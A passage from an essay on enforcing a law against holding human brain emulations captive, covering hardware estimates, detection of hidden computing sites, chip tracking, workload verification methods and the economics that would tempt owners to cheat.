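| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Detailed electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10 million | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| Chemistry inside neurons | 10^25 | 10 billion | 1,000,000 | 12.5 million |

A spiking model records when each neuron fires and how strong each connection is. Detailed electrophysiology divides every neuron into thousands of compartments and calculates the electrical state of each. The experts at the workshop behind the roadmap tended to expect that spiking neurons would be enough, perhaps with membrane states and some chemistry added. The roadmap's printed figure for spiking neurons, 10^18 operations a second, may be ten times too low, because its inputs (10^15 connections, each needing ten operations a thousand times a second) multiply to 10^19.

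Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They considered a simpler model, with neurons like those in the fruit fly model, and a more complex one, in which each neuron has five compartments and its connections strengthen or weaken with recent use. They conclude that a human brain would need a very large cluster, though not one beyond xAI's Colossus, which began with about 100,000 H100s. Neither model could form lasting new memories, so neither would be very useful as a worker.

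*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the more complex case would take about 209,000 H100 chips. The model needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98% of them for the connections between neurons. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 14,000 chips would be enough, but an H100 reaches that speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers, as AI models do. The calculations for a brain are scattered and irregular, and an H100 performs only about 67 trillion of those a second, a fifteenth as many.

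Better software could reduce the hardware needed again. A simple program updates every connection 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron fires only a few times a second. An event-driven program updates a connection only when a signal arrives. By the essay's estimate, this would cut the computation for the whole simulation by a factor of 10 to 50, even after the extra work of tracking the signals.

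After that saving, memory becomes the bottleneck. The computer has to hold the state of 170 trillion connections whether or not they are active, and it needs extra memory for the changes that let an emulation learn. The essay estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 20,000 as the central figure. The lower figures assume that programmers can delete most of the weak connections without harm, which nobody has shown. According to the essay, Anthropic's AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendices containing these calculations. The range is best treated as a rough guide to what present chips could do.

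Experiments don't suggest that the estimate of the hardware needed is too high. In 2024 researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, at about 1/120 of the speed of a real brain.

Specialised hardware might do better than H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues mention Intel's Hala Point, which has circuits modelled on neurons and supports 128 billion connections. About 1,300 of these systems would be needed to match the essay's 170 trillion. Each draws at most 2.6 kilowatts, so together they would use up to about 3.5 MW, a third of what 10,000 H100s use. However, their neurons are simple, and joining so many systems into one brain would be a large engineering problem.

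The lowest serious estimate comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suggested in 2020 that about 10^15 operations a second might be enough to match the brain's abilities. One H100 can run at that speed, but copying a particular person is a different task from matching the brain's abilities. Developers might get closer to Carlsmith's figure by distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate a full emulation. According to the essay, this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but probably would not preserve how someone's beliefs and memories change over years. A distilled network might also match only the person's outputs. It would then be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, and legislators would have to decide whether the freedom law covered it.

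### How fast could an emulation run?

Present hardware could not run an emulation at 1,000 times human speed, the speed Hanson expects to be typical. The essay puts the limit at about five times.

The limit comes from the need to keep thousands of chips synchronized. The model simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to exchange results before the next step. At 100 times human speed, each step has to finish in a microsecond, about the time one message takes to cross the network and return. At 1,000 times, it has to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres.

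A very fast emulation would therefore need a compact computer as well as a powerful one. Hardware that fit an emulated brain into a few racks would be dangerous for a captive because it would both make extreme speeds possible and be much easier to overlook.

### What searchers can find

The best evidence on hidden computing comes from research on proposed international treaties to limit the most advanced AI. These treaties would fail if a country could train a banned system in a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight treaty proposals and asked at what size each method of enforcement stops working. They found that the search for hidden sites fails first.

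Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and data centres differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
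| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of business premises |

A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of tall cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 100 chips would stand out less, because it fits into a 12-metre container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

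Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Their main test used a program Joshua Clymer wrote to find data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

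Four sites are very few, and the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range, equivalent to 3,200 to 10,000 chips. Its perfect score on large sites also doesn't show how many ordinary factories it would flag by mistake. The same uncertainty about false positives weakened the first attempt to identify fishing vessels with forced labour from their movements.

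Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre, unlike most offices and shops, uses about as much power at three in the morning as at noon. But smelters, paper mills and cold stores also run day and night, and so do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A utility will notice a steady load of 10 MW, but cannot tell from it what the customer is doing. A steady load of 100 kW could come from any of a great many businesses with refrigerators. Satellite images and electricity records are most useful together, because a building that looks ordinary from above may use a surprising amount of power.

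Instruments placed near a building can detect vibration and noise from its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these instruments useful for confirming a suspicion but not for finding a site, and privacy law may restrict their use.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared data centres as a separate task and relies mainly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement. Its proposals cover sites that use thousands of chips for months and deliberately leave smaller users alone. A site of that size needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom could reveal it, whereas a container of chips may need only one person.

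Koopmanschap and Barten list several limits of their work. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data. It shows that investigators can find sites of that size, but it doesn't establish the smallest site they could find, and intelligence agencies may already do better. But the estimates assume that the owner makes no effort to hide the site. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates also ignore legal and commercial obstacles, which could prevent searches that are technically possible.

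If these figures are roughly right, one emulation on today's chips would need a site at or above the detection threshold. A determined government might still hide such a site, but a private owner could not run a few captive emulations in a basement at close to human speed.

### From chips to captives

A simple calculation shows how much forced labour a hidden site could hold. Let C be the site's computing in operations a second, and c the operations a second that one emulation needs at human speed. If the site runs N copies at s times human speed, then at most

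N × s = C / c.

The left side is the number of years of emulated life the site produces per calendar year. The site's computing power sets an upper limit on this number, regardless of how many copies run or how fast they run.

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents does 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second. If an emulation running at human speed needs 10^18 operations a second, the site can run ten. If better software cuts that to 10^16, the site can run 1,000 at human speed, or 100 at ten times human speed.

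| Operations a second per emulation | 100 chips | 10,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10^16 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^18 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10^22 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

A fraction means that one emulation would run more slowly than a human. At 10^22, a site of 10,000 chips could run one emulation at a thousandth of human speed, so it would live through less than nine hours in a year. Running it at full speed would take 10 million chips, about half of all the AI chips in the world, and 10,000 MW of power, which would be hard to conceal.

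These figures are upper limits because they assume that the owner uses every operation a chip can perform, and they ignore memory. According to the table, a 10,000-chip site could run ten emulations if each needs 10^18 operations per second. But the site has only 800 terabytes of fast memory, and the roadmap estimates that one emulation needs 8,000. By the 2026 essay's range, the site could hold one at most.

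The last column gives a rough ceiling for the whole world. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

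If all those chips ran captive emulations that each needed 10^16 operations a second, there would be 100,000 captives, compared with about 23.7 million people in forced labour imposed by private actors. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, the essay's central figure, there would be 50. Newer chips do the work of several H100s, so the ceiling is somewhat higher. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or what it runs. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

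Since human emulation is probably decades away, these ceilings will have moved by the time they matter. Satellites and utilities detect heat and power, and neither reveals how much computing a site does with its electricity. The number of emulations at a site is therefore

P × e / c,

where P is the power it uses and e is the number of operations its chips perform per joule of energy. For the H100, with cooling included, e is about 10^12. If the detection threshold stays at 10 MW while chips become more efficient, each site below it can hold more captives.

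If chip efficiency doubles every two years, chips will be about 1,000 times more efficient in 20 years. An emulation running at 10^18 operations a second would then use one kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater, so a 100 kW container could run 100 of them and a 10 MW site could run 10,000. At 10^22 operations a second, a single emulation would still need a 10 MW site. How much detail an emulation requires could therefore matter more than any likely improvement in satellites.

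Memory may slow this down, because it has improved less than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer in 2004, with El Capitan, its American counterpart two decades later. Processing speed rose about 42,400-fold between the two, but memory rose only 540-fold. If memory continues to limit emulations, they may take longer to become small enough to hide than the gains in processing speed would suggest.

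Greater efficiency would allow more captives to be kept below the threshold, and cheaper chips would let more people afford to keep them. At present only large companies and governments could buy 20,000 advanced chips, so the police would have few suspects. If that much hardware cost only as much as a car, they would have to consider millions of households.

### Malaysia's search for illegal miners

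Investigators have found computing sites much smaller than the satellite research would suggest. Cryptocurrency miners run specialised computers day and night to earn new coins. Electricity is their main expense, and in Malaysia many steal it. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, identified 13,827 premises where miners did so between 2020 and August 2025, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The utility put its losses at 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion), or some 330,000 ringgit per site.

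The police have seized more than 75,000 machines and arrested 629 people since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports 3,049 raids, which is about 25 machines per raid. A mining machine draws one to three kilowatts, depending on the model, so the machines seized in an average raid would draw roughly 25 to 75 kilowatts. That is less than a container of 100 H100s would use, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site of that size to have no distinctive power use.

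The miners were found because they stole electricity, either by bypassing their meters or by tapping the power lines. A utility can detect such theft by comparing the electricity it sends to an area with the amount its customers pay for. Tenaga Nasional responded with smart-meter monitoring and a database of suspect premises. An owner of hidden emulations who paid for the electricity would not create this discrepancy. The Malaysian record therefore shows that a utility can find thousands of small computing sites whose operators steal power, but it gives little evidence of how many a utility could find among paying customers.

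Even with this advantage, the campaign hasn't ended the theft. A deputy minister put the losses at 700 million ringgit a year in Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026), compared with an average of about 800 million from 2020 to August 2025. He said miners were also using houses and warned landlords to watch their tenants. In the state of Melaka, detected cases rose from 30 in 2024 to 85 in 2025, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026). A state official took this as a sign that mining was spreading, though a more thorough search would also have raised the count.

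The police made about one arrest for every five raids. Some sites are unoccupied, and the Melaka figures were released after an operation to cut off the supply to one such house. Similar raids on hidden emulations could help the victims even if the owner escaped, because the victims would be on the seized machines.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Governments could also track the chips themselves, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record almost every chip.

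Under the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a registered data centre. Governments would normally refuse permission to transfer chips outside the system. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production.

Tracking chips works better than searching for hidden sites because it doesn't depend on the size of the site. If a register lists a million chips and an audit finds 999,900, the count shows that 100 are missing, even though they would fit in a container that no satellite could distinguish from its surroundings. The register also shows who had them last, which gives investigators a suspect. A judge who would never approve a search of every building in a city may approve a search of that person's premises.

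Tracking would also make the search for buildings a temporary problem. If every new chip went into a registered site, investigators would need to find only the chips sold before the register began, and those would become less dangerous as they aged. If new chips became 1,000 times more efficient than today's H100s, running an emulation on H100s would take 1,000 times as much electricity as running it on new chips, and would be much easier to notice.

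The system has weak points. Stealing 100 chips in transit is easier than stealing 10,000, and 100 will be enough if emulations become cheap to run. Secret chip factories are not feasible now but could become so if older, simpler chips were good enough. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory would still be easier to find than the computers it supplied. Enforcement also costs more as the number of owners grows. And a register helps only if the countries that make and buy the chips take part, but perhaps only a few of them would have a freedom law.

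The most serious gap is that Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, leaving out ordinary processors and gaming graphics cards. This matters little while an emulation needs thousands of H100s. But if one could eventually run on a few graphics cards, governments would have to either register the parts of every gaming computer or accept that they could not count the machines capable of running a captive emulation.

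## Could an inspector tell what a known computer is running?

An inspector who could attach instruments to a computer would have a fair chance of detecting computation its owner hadn't declared. It would be much harder to show that the undeclared program was an emulation, and harder still to show that the emulation was suffering.

Most research on such checks, like the research on hidden data centres, concerns AI treaties. It assumes that the cheat is a government with a large budget, whereas a freedom law would mostly deal with companies and individuals. But it also concentrates on large sites, and Baker and colleagues warn that small jobs could go undetected because they fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors.

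### Measurements from outside the chip

The current a chip draws varies with the work it does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted work was running a small language model or sitting idle. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches in which the chip was training a model, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes in the test, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

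This design suits a freedom law because the detector needs no examples of forbidden work, and nobody has a human emulation to record. But an alarm shows only that the work is undeclared. When the chip ran harmless non-AI programs that were not on the list, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time.

The reference recordings are the weak point. When they covered only one permitted task, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. But if an owner ran forbidden work during the recording, the monitor could later miss that work without showing any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and repeat it over several sessions, because with references from one session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A private computer may run hundreds of programs, and each would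 need its own recordings.

Power readings are a poorer guide to how much computing a machine has done, because the energy cost of an operation depends on the numbers involved and the chip's settings. Suppose an owner declares a job of C operations, and honest versions of that job use between r_low and r_high joules per operation. The inspector has to accept any reading up to r_high × C. If the job really ran at r_low, the unexplained energy could pay for

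hidden operations = C × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden,

where r_hidden is the energy cost of each hidden operation. Say the job has 100 trillion operations, at 1 to 1.5 joules per trillion, and hidden work costs 0.5 joules per trillion. The reading would then leave room for another 100 trillion operations, if the machine had time to do them.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured power use on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips process some number formats faster than others.) They devised a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. When they assumed that inspectors could re-run the declared work and observe the chip's settings, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 times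 that capacity under the strictest conditions.

If that limit held at a site with a million H100s, the unexplained 5.9% would be 59,000 chips, enough for about three emulations at 20,000 chips each. At a site with 10,000 H100s, it would be 590 chips, too few for one emulation today but plenty if emulations needed far fewer chips.

An inspector could look for a rhythm in a whole building's power use. AI training alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. In simulations, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them. An emulation running at human speed, in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, would repeat its cycle 10,000 times a second, far too fast for a building's meter that might take ten readings a second. The sensor the paper used on a single chip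 took about 200,000 readings a second and might detect the cycle, but nobody has tried.

Inspectors could also sample the data passing between chips and check whether it fits the declared job. Baker and colleagues say that tapping every chip would require redesigning the equipment that connects the chips. Taps between servers would be easier to build but would reveal less, and each could fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds.

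Limiting the traffic may be simpler than reading it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links can carry text but not the data needed to train a large model. They estimated that this could be ready in under a year. The slow links should also stop anyone from running an emulation across thousands of chips at a useful speed, because those chips have to exchange results at every step. Nobody would need to recognise the emulation, but the slow links wouldn't stop one small enough to fit in a single group.

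### Signed reports from the chip

A chip can also report what its owner has loaded. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software. That software can calculate a hash of each program and data file and sign it with a secret key stored in the chip. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any digit of the file changes. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with those of the declared files. The chip must also count its reports, so that an owner can't delete one unnoticed.

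Parts of this system exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced chips with Confidential Computing, which protects data while a program uses it, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technology with the AI company Anthropic. Developers have also released a limited version of the signed reports. A complete version that a determined owner could not defeat is still a proposal. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies. The owner of a private server also has unlimited time alone with the chip, and Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. But most private owners have far less skill and money than a government, so an imperfect chip might still stop many of them.

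Confidential Computing could also protect emulations directly. It can keep data secret from the machine's owner, so an emulation might be able to run on a host's computer without the host being able to read or copy its file, though the host could still switch it off.

### Re-running declared work

Suppose an owner declares that a computer spent the month simulating the weather. The owner saves the state of the program at regular intervals. An inspector picks some intervals at random, re-runs the program from the start of each one and checks that it arrives at the next saved state. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and the inspector re-runs k of them, the chance of catching at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Twenty checks have an 88% chance of exposing an owner who faked a tenth of the intervals, but only an 18% chance if the owner faked a hundredth.

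Honest re-runs don't always match, because computers round numbers. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, since it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 101. *LLM-42* (2026) gives this kind of rounding as the reason language models can produce different answers to the same question, and reports that two popular programs for running them, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a method that removes the variation. *DiFR* (2025) shows that outsiders can verify a language model's output even when the variation remains. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to exact repetition and think engineers can overcome all of them.

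Even if every re-run matches, the computer may also have done other work. Inspectors would have to add up the declared jobs and show that they account for nearly all of the computer's capacity. That is difficult because chips run at from under 1% to about 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the job and how well programmers have written it.

Re-running also can't expose a false label. If an owner declared a captive emulation as a weather simulation and handed over the real program, the results would match. The inspector would have made the captive live through the sampled intervals again, and would still have to study the code to discover the lie. For an emulation that had worked for 1,000 of its own years, re-running 1% of that time would add ten years of forced labour.

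| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensor on each chip | Whether the work resembles declared work | Tested on one chip |
| Power meter for a building | Whether the load has the rhythm of AI training | Tested in simulation |
| Data taps between servers | Whether traffic fits the declared job | Proposed |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That no job needing fast links spans several groups | Proposed, using existing equipment |
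| Signed reports | Which files the owner loaded | Limited versions, with known security flaws |
| Re-running | Whether a declared job gives the declared result | Works for language models; a version secure against cheating is still a proposal |

### Rice's theorem and the list of permitted programs

Some sceptics doubt that inspection could work even in principle, partly on the grounds that looking inside a running program disturbs it. Monitoring software slows a computer down. Attackers have also stolen encryption keys just by timing how a machine uses its memory, so an inspector with deep access could do real damage. Sensors on the power supply avoid the slowdown. To protect secrets, Baker and colleagues propose analysing the data on secure computers that release very little information, such as a pass or a fail.

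A deeper objection relies on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, meaning the output, if any, that they give for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether a given program has it.

The proof shows that a checker for such a property could be used to solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose someone has a checker for property P, and that a program that never produces output lacks P. (If it has P, the same proof works for the opposite property.) Let G be a program that has P. To find out whether another program M stops on input x, the person could write a new program that runs M on x, ignores the result and then does whatever G does. If M stops, the new program computes the same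 thing as G and has P. If M never stops, the new program never produces output and lacks P. Running the checker on the new program would therefore show whether M stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

So no inspector can have a perfect test for harmful behaviour that works on every possible program. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is an emulation, because two programs can give the same outputs through different internal steps, and only one of them may be an emulation. But similar proofs also rule out a general test for many facts about a program's internal steps.

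A rule that only declared and recognisable programs may run avoids the problem. The inspector only has to check whether the file on the machine matches one on a list of declared programs, rather than work out what an arbitrary program will do. A computer can compare two files digit by digit, and the comparison always ends. Scher and Thiergart describe such a list for AI chips. An international authority would approve jobs such as running a particular language model on a particular type of server, and the chips would run nothing else.

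The list must cover data as well as programs. An emulation could run on a general neuron simulator, with a data file holding everything that makes it a particular person. An inspector who approved the simulator and ignored the file would miss every captive run on that simulator. The rule also bans many harmless programs until someone has examined them, and a programmer may change a program dozens of times a day, creating a new version to examine each time. This would be tolerable in a large data centre that runs the same few jobs for months, but very burdensome on private computers.

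### Encrypted and scattered minds

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage, but the computer has to decrypt the file to use it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted, so an inspector who saw every number in the machine might learn nothing about what they meant.

In a toy version, the secret key is 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the owner adds a small even number and a multiple of 101. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0.

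- 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 707 = 714.
- 0 becomes 0 + 4 + 505 = 509.
- Their sum is 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11. That is odd, so the answer is 1, and 1 + 0 = 1.
- Their product is 363,426, which leaves a remainder of 28. That is even, so the answer is 0, and 1 × 0 = 0.

A computer without the key could do both calculations without learning the numbers or the answers. Addition and multiplication are enough to build any calculation of fixed length. But each multiplication makes the small part grow. Multiplying the product by 714 again should give 0, but the small part is now 28 × 7 = 196, which is more than 101. The remainder is 95, which is odd, so the owner gets 1 instead. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way to shrink the small part without decrypting the data, but a computer has to do this repeatedly, which is one of the main reasons the technique is slow.

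On ordinary processors, homomorphic encryption makes a calculation roughly a thousand to a million times slower, depending on the task. If it ran 10,000 times slower, an emulation that needs 20,000 H100s would need 200 million to keep its speed, about ten times as many as all the AI chips that Epoch AI counted. On its original 20,000 chips, the emulation would live through about 53 minutes in a year.

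Even if chips became so efficient that an unencrypted emulation used one kilowatt, the slowdown from encryption would raise that to 10 megawatts, enough to make the building conspicuous. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $8.8 million a year instead of about $880. Chips designed for encrypted computing are reducing the slowdown, and if it fell to a factor of 100, the encrypted emulation would use 100 kilowatts and cost about $88,000 a year. A rule that only recognisable programs may run would still forbid it, because an inspector couldn't identify the program unless someone decrypted it. But hospitals and banks also have good reasons to compute on encrypted data, and they would need some way to satisfy the inspector.

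An owner could instead split the calculation among several computers so that none of them holds readable data. A salary of 50,000, for example, could be stored as 83,112 on one machine and −33,112 on another. The machines have to exchange messages as they work, and a message between cities takes perhaps ten milliseconds, so an emulation that needed one exchange per step would run at no more than a hundredth of human speed. Machines in the same building could exchange messages much faster, but an inspector could examine them all together.

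Criminals already hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and they might try to run an emulation the same way. The hijacked computers would be scattered, so the emulation would face the same delays, and the owners would have reason to find out why their computers had become slow.

### Recognising an emulation

An inspector who found an undeclared program would still have to show that it was an emulation. Its size and structure would help, because each neuron in a full brain model connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, while a language model consists mostly of dense tables of numbers in repeated layers. But a neuroscientist's simulation might have the same size and structure without reproducing any particular person. A distilled emulation, which is an ordinary network trained to imitate a full emulation, would look much like any other AI system.

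A match between the file and a registered brain scan would be stronger evidence. The inspector could compare the wiring, most of which should change slowly. Comparing hashes would not work, because an emulation's file changes whenever it runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector compares 1,000 features of the wiring, and that each matches half the time in unrelated brains and 95% of the time in a copy that has lived separately for years. An unrelated brain would match on about 500 features, give or take 30, and a copy on about 950, so even a small sample of the wiring could identify the person.

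The comparison works only if the inspector can tell which neuron in one file corresponds to which in the other, and an owner could make that difficult by rearranging the file. It also misses anyone whose scan is not in the register. A register of complete scans would be a prime target for thieves, so it would be safer to store only the features needed for the comparison, which would be far too few to rebuild anyone.

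Altered and partial emulations are harder to classify. Counting neurons is a poor test because about four-fifths of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement. A few people born without a cerebellum have lived into adulthood, so an owner could delete an emulation's cerebellum and leave somebody who could still think and suffer. Surgeons have also removed half of the cerebrum from children with severe epilepsy, and nobody doubts that these children are still people. A law that protected only complete brains would exclude emulations with similar parts missing, but a law that protected every fragment might cover a model of the retina.

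A legislature could require a licence for any large model with the structure of a human brain, whether or not it was a person. Inspectors would then not have to decide which models were people. But neuroscientists would have more paperwork, and the requirement would still not cover distilled emulations.

### Testing for suffering

Even an inspector who is certain that a computer is running an emulation can't tell from that whether the emulation feels anything. Many philosophers think that a program with the same causal organisation as a brain would have the same experiences. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, hold that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious whatever program it ran. An inspector can't settle this by testing the emulation, because both sides expect the same behaviour from it, including reports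 of pain.

Anders Sandberg has proposed assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the brain it came from, and treating it accordingly. If a freedom law adopted this assumption, inspectors would only have to show what the program was and what the owner had done to it.

Inspectors could learn something about how an emulated mind had been treated without running it. Logs might contain the owner's threats, or show that the owner had sent signals along the simulated nerves that carry pain. In an emulation close to a normal brain, a neuroscientist might also recognise distress in a saved state. If the owner had heavily altered the mind, inspectors might have to run it and see what it did next to learn what a pattern of activity meant.

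An emulation might wake up terrified even if the inspector started it in quiet surroundings and only asked questions, and it would not have agreed to be woken. Doctors have a similar problem with unconscious patients, so they give urgent treatment on the assumption that the patient would want it, and ask as soon as the patient can answer. An inspector could do the same with most emulations, but not with one whose owner had removed its ability to speak or refuse.

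## Would owners gain enough from hidden emulations to break the law?

Weak inspection matters less if few owners want to cheat. An owner who only wants money would gain little from captive emulations if free ones worked for barely more than their running cost. The gain would be much larger if wages stayed high, and an owner who wants power over somebody may not care about wages.

### Russian serfs and the minimum wage

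Hanson sets out the argument about wages in a blog post, *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, which begins with a 2006 passage by the economist Paul Krugman. Krugman argued that enslaving a man is pointless unless his wage as a free worker would be well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him. By 1300 Europe was so crowded that wages were close to subsistence, and serfdom had withered away. In the sixteenth century, gunpowder let Russia push back the steppe nomads and farm the rich land of Ukraine. Workers became scarce, and landowners tied peasants to the land rather than pay more to compete for them.

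Hanson sees the same danger for emulations. People who dislike the idea of emulations earning subsistence wages often propose a minimum wage or a limit on copying. Either measure would keep wages above the cost of running an emulation. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, Hanson expects many people to copy emulations onto secret computers and torture them into working. Inspectors would have great trouble finding those computers, so he would rather let wages fall until hiding emulations brings little profit.

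Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, uses a model to explain Russian serfdom. Where good land is free, a landlord has to pay a hired man as much as the man could earn on his own farm, which leaves the landlord nothing. A country can therefore have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three. The Russian government wanted landowners who could serve as soldiers, so it took away the peasants' right to move. Domar added that if the population had kept growing, wages would eventually have sunk to subsistence and made serfdom pointless.

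The history only partly fits this model. The Black Death made English workers scarce after 1348, yet serfdom did not return. Domar suggested that landowners were divided, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. Newer evidence gives his theory more support. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) describes research on more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757, which found harsher serfdom where there was more land per worker, after allowing for other influences.

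Scarce labour seems to tempt employers to use coercion, but whether they can depends partly on the government. The Russian state supported its lords, but under a freedom law the state would oppose the owner of a hidden emulation, who would have to guard his captives secretly and at his own expense.

### When does cheating pay?

These costs and gains fit into a simple formula. Let w be the lawful wage of an emulation for a year, s its running cost, and m the yearly cost of guarding and hiding a captive. Let p be the chance of punishment in a year and F the penalty, expressed in money. Holding one captive pays when

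w − s − m > pF.

The left side is what the owner saves by not hiring a free emulation, and the right side is the expected penalty. Suppose s is 100 and m is zero.

| Lawful wage | Gain from cheating | Chance of punishment needed, if the penalty is 1,000 | Penalty needed, if the chance is 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 0.1% | 14,000 |
| 110 | 10 | 1% | 140,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 10% | 1.4 million |
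| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 12.6 million |

If the penalty is 1,000 and the wage is 101, any chance of punishment above 0.1% deters an owner. If a minimum wage raises the wage to 200, the chance must exceed 10% to deter them. The bottom row has the same ratio of wage to cost as Hanson's example of $100 and $10.

The last column is based on the conviction rate for human victims, about one labour-trafficking conviction a year for every 14,000 people in private forced labour outside the sex industry. At that rate, a penalty of 1,000 averages out to only 0.07 a year per captive, so even a gain of 1 outweighs it. If the police were no better at catching the owners of emulations, very low wages and a moderate penalty would not be enough to deter them.

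Hanson's remedy therefore depends heavily on m, which may well be large enough. At a wage of 101, an owner loses money if guarding and hiding a captive adds more than 1% to its running cost. A reader of Overcoming Bias made the same point, noting that if the surplus were 0.1%, a monitoring program costing 0.1% as much as the emulation would use it up. A small hidden server would probably also cost more to run per emulation than a large, efficient data centre, and encrypting its work would cost far more still. But the same reader noted that an owner could train one emulation to expect harsh punishment and then copy it, which would spread the cost of training over all the copies.

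The number of captives also affects how well a penalty deters. At a wage of 101, an owner with 1,000 captives gains 1,000 a year. If the law imposes the same penalty of 1,000 for any number of captives, he breaks even when punished every year. One captive running at 1,000 times human speed would earn him just as much. A sensible penalty would therefore rise with the years of work the owner had extracted. But a fine can't take more than he has, and a prison term can't last longer than he lives.

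### What human forced labour earns

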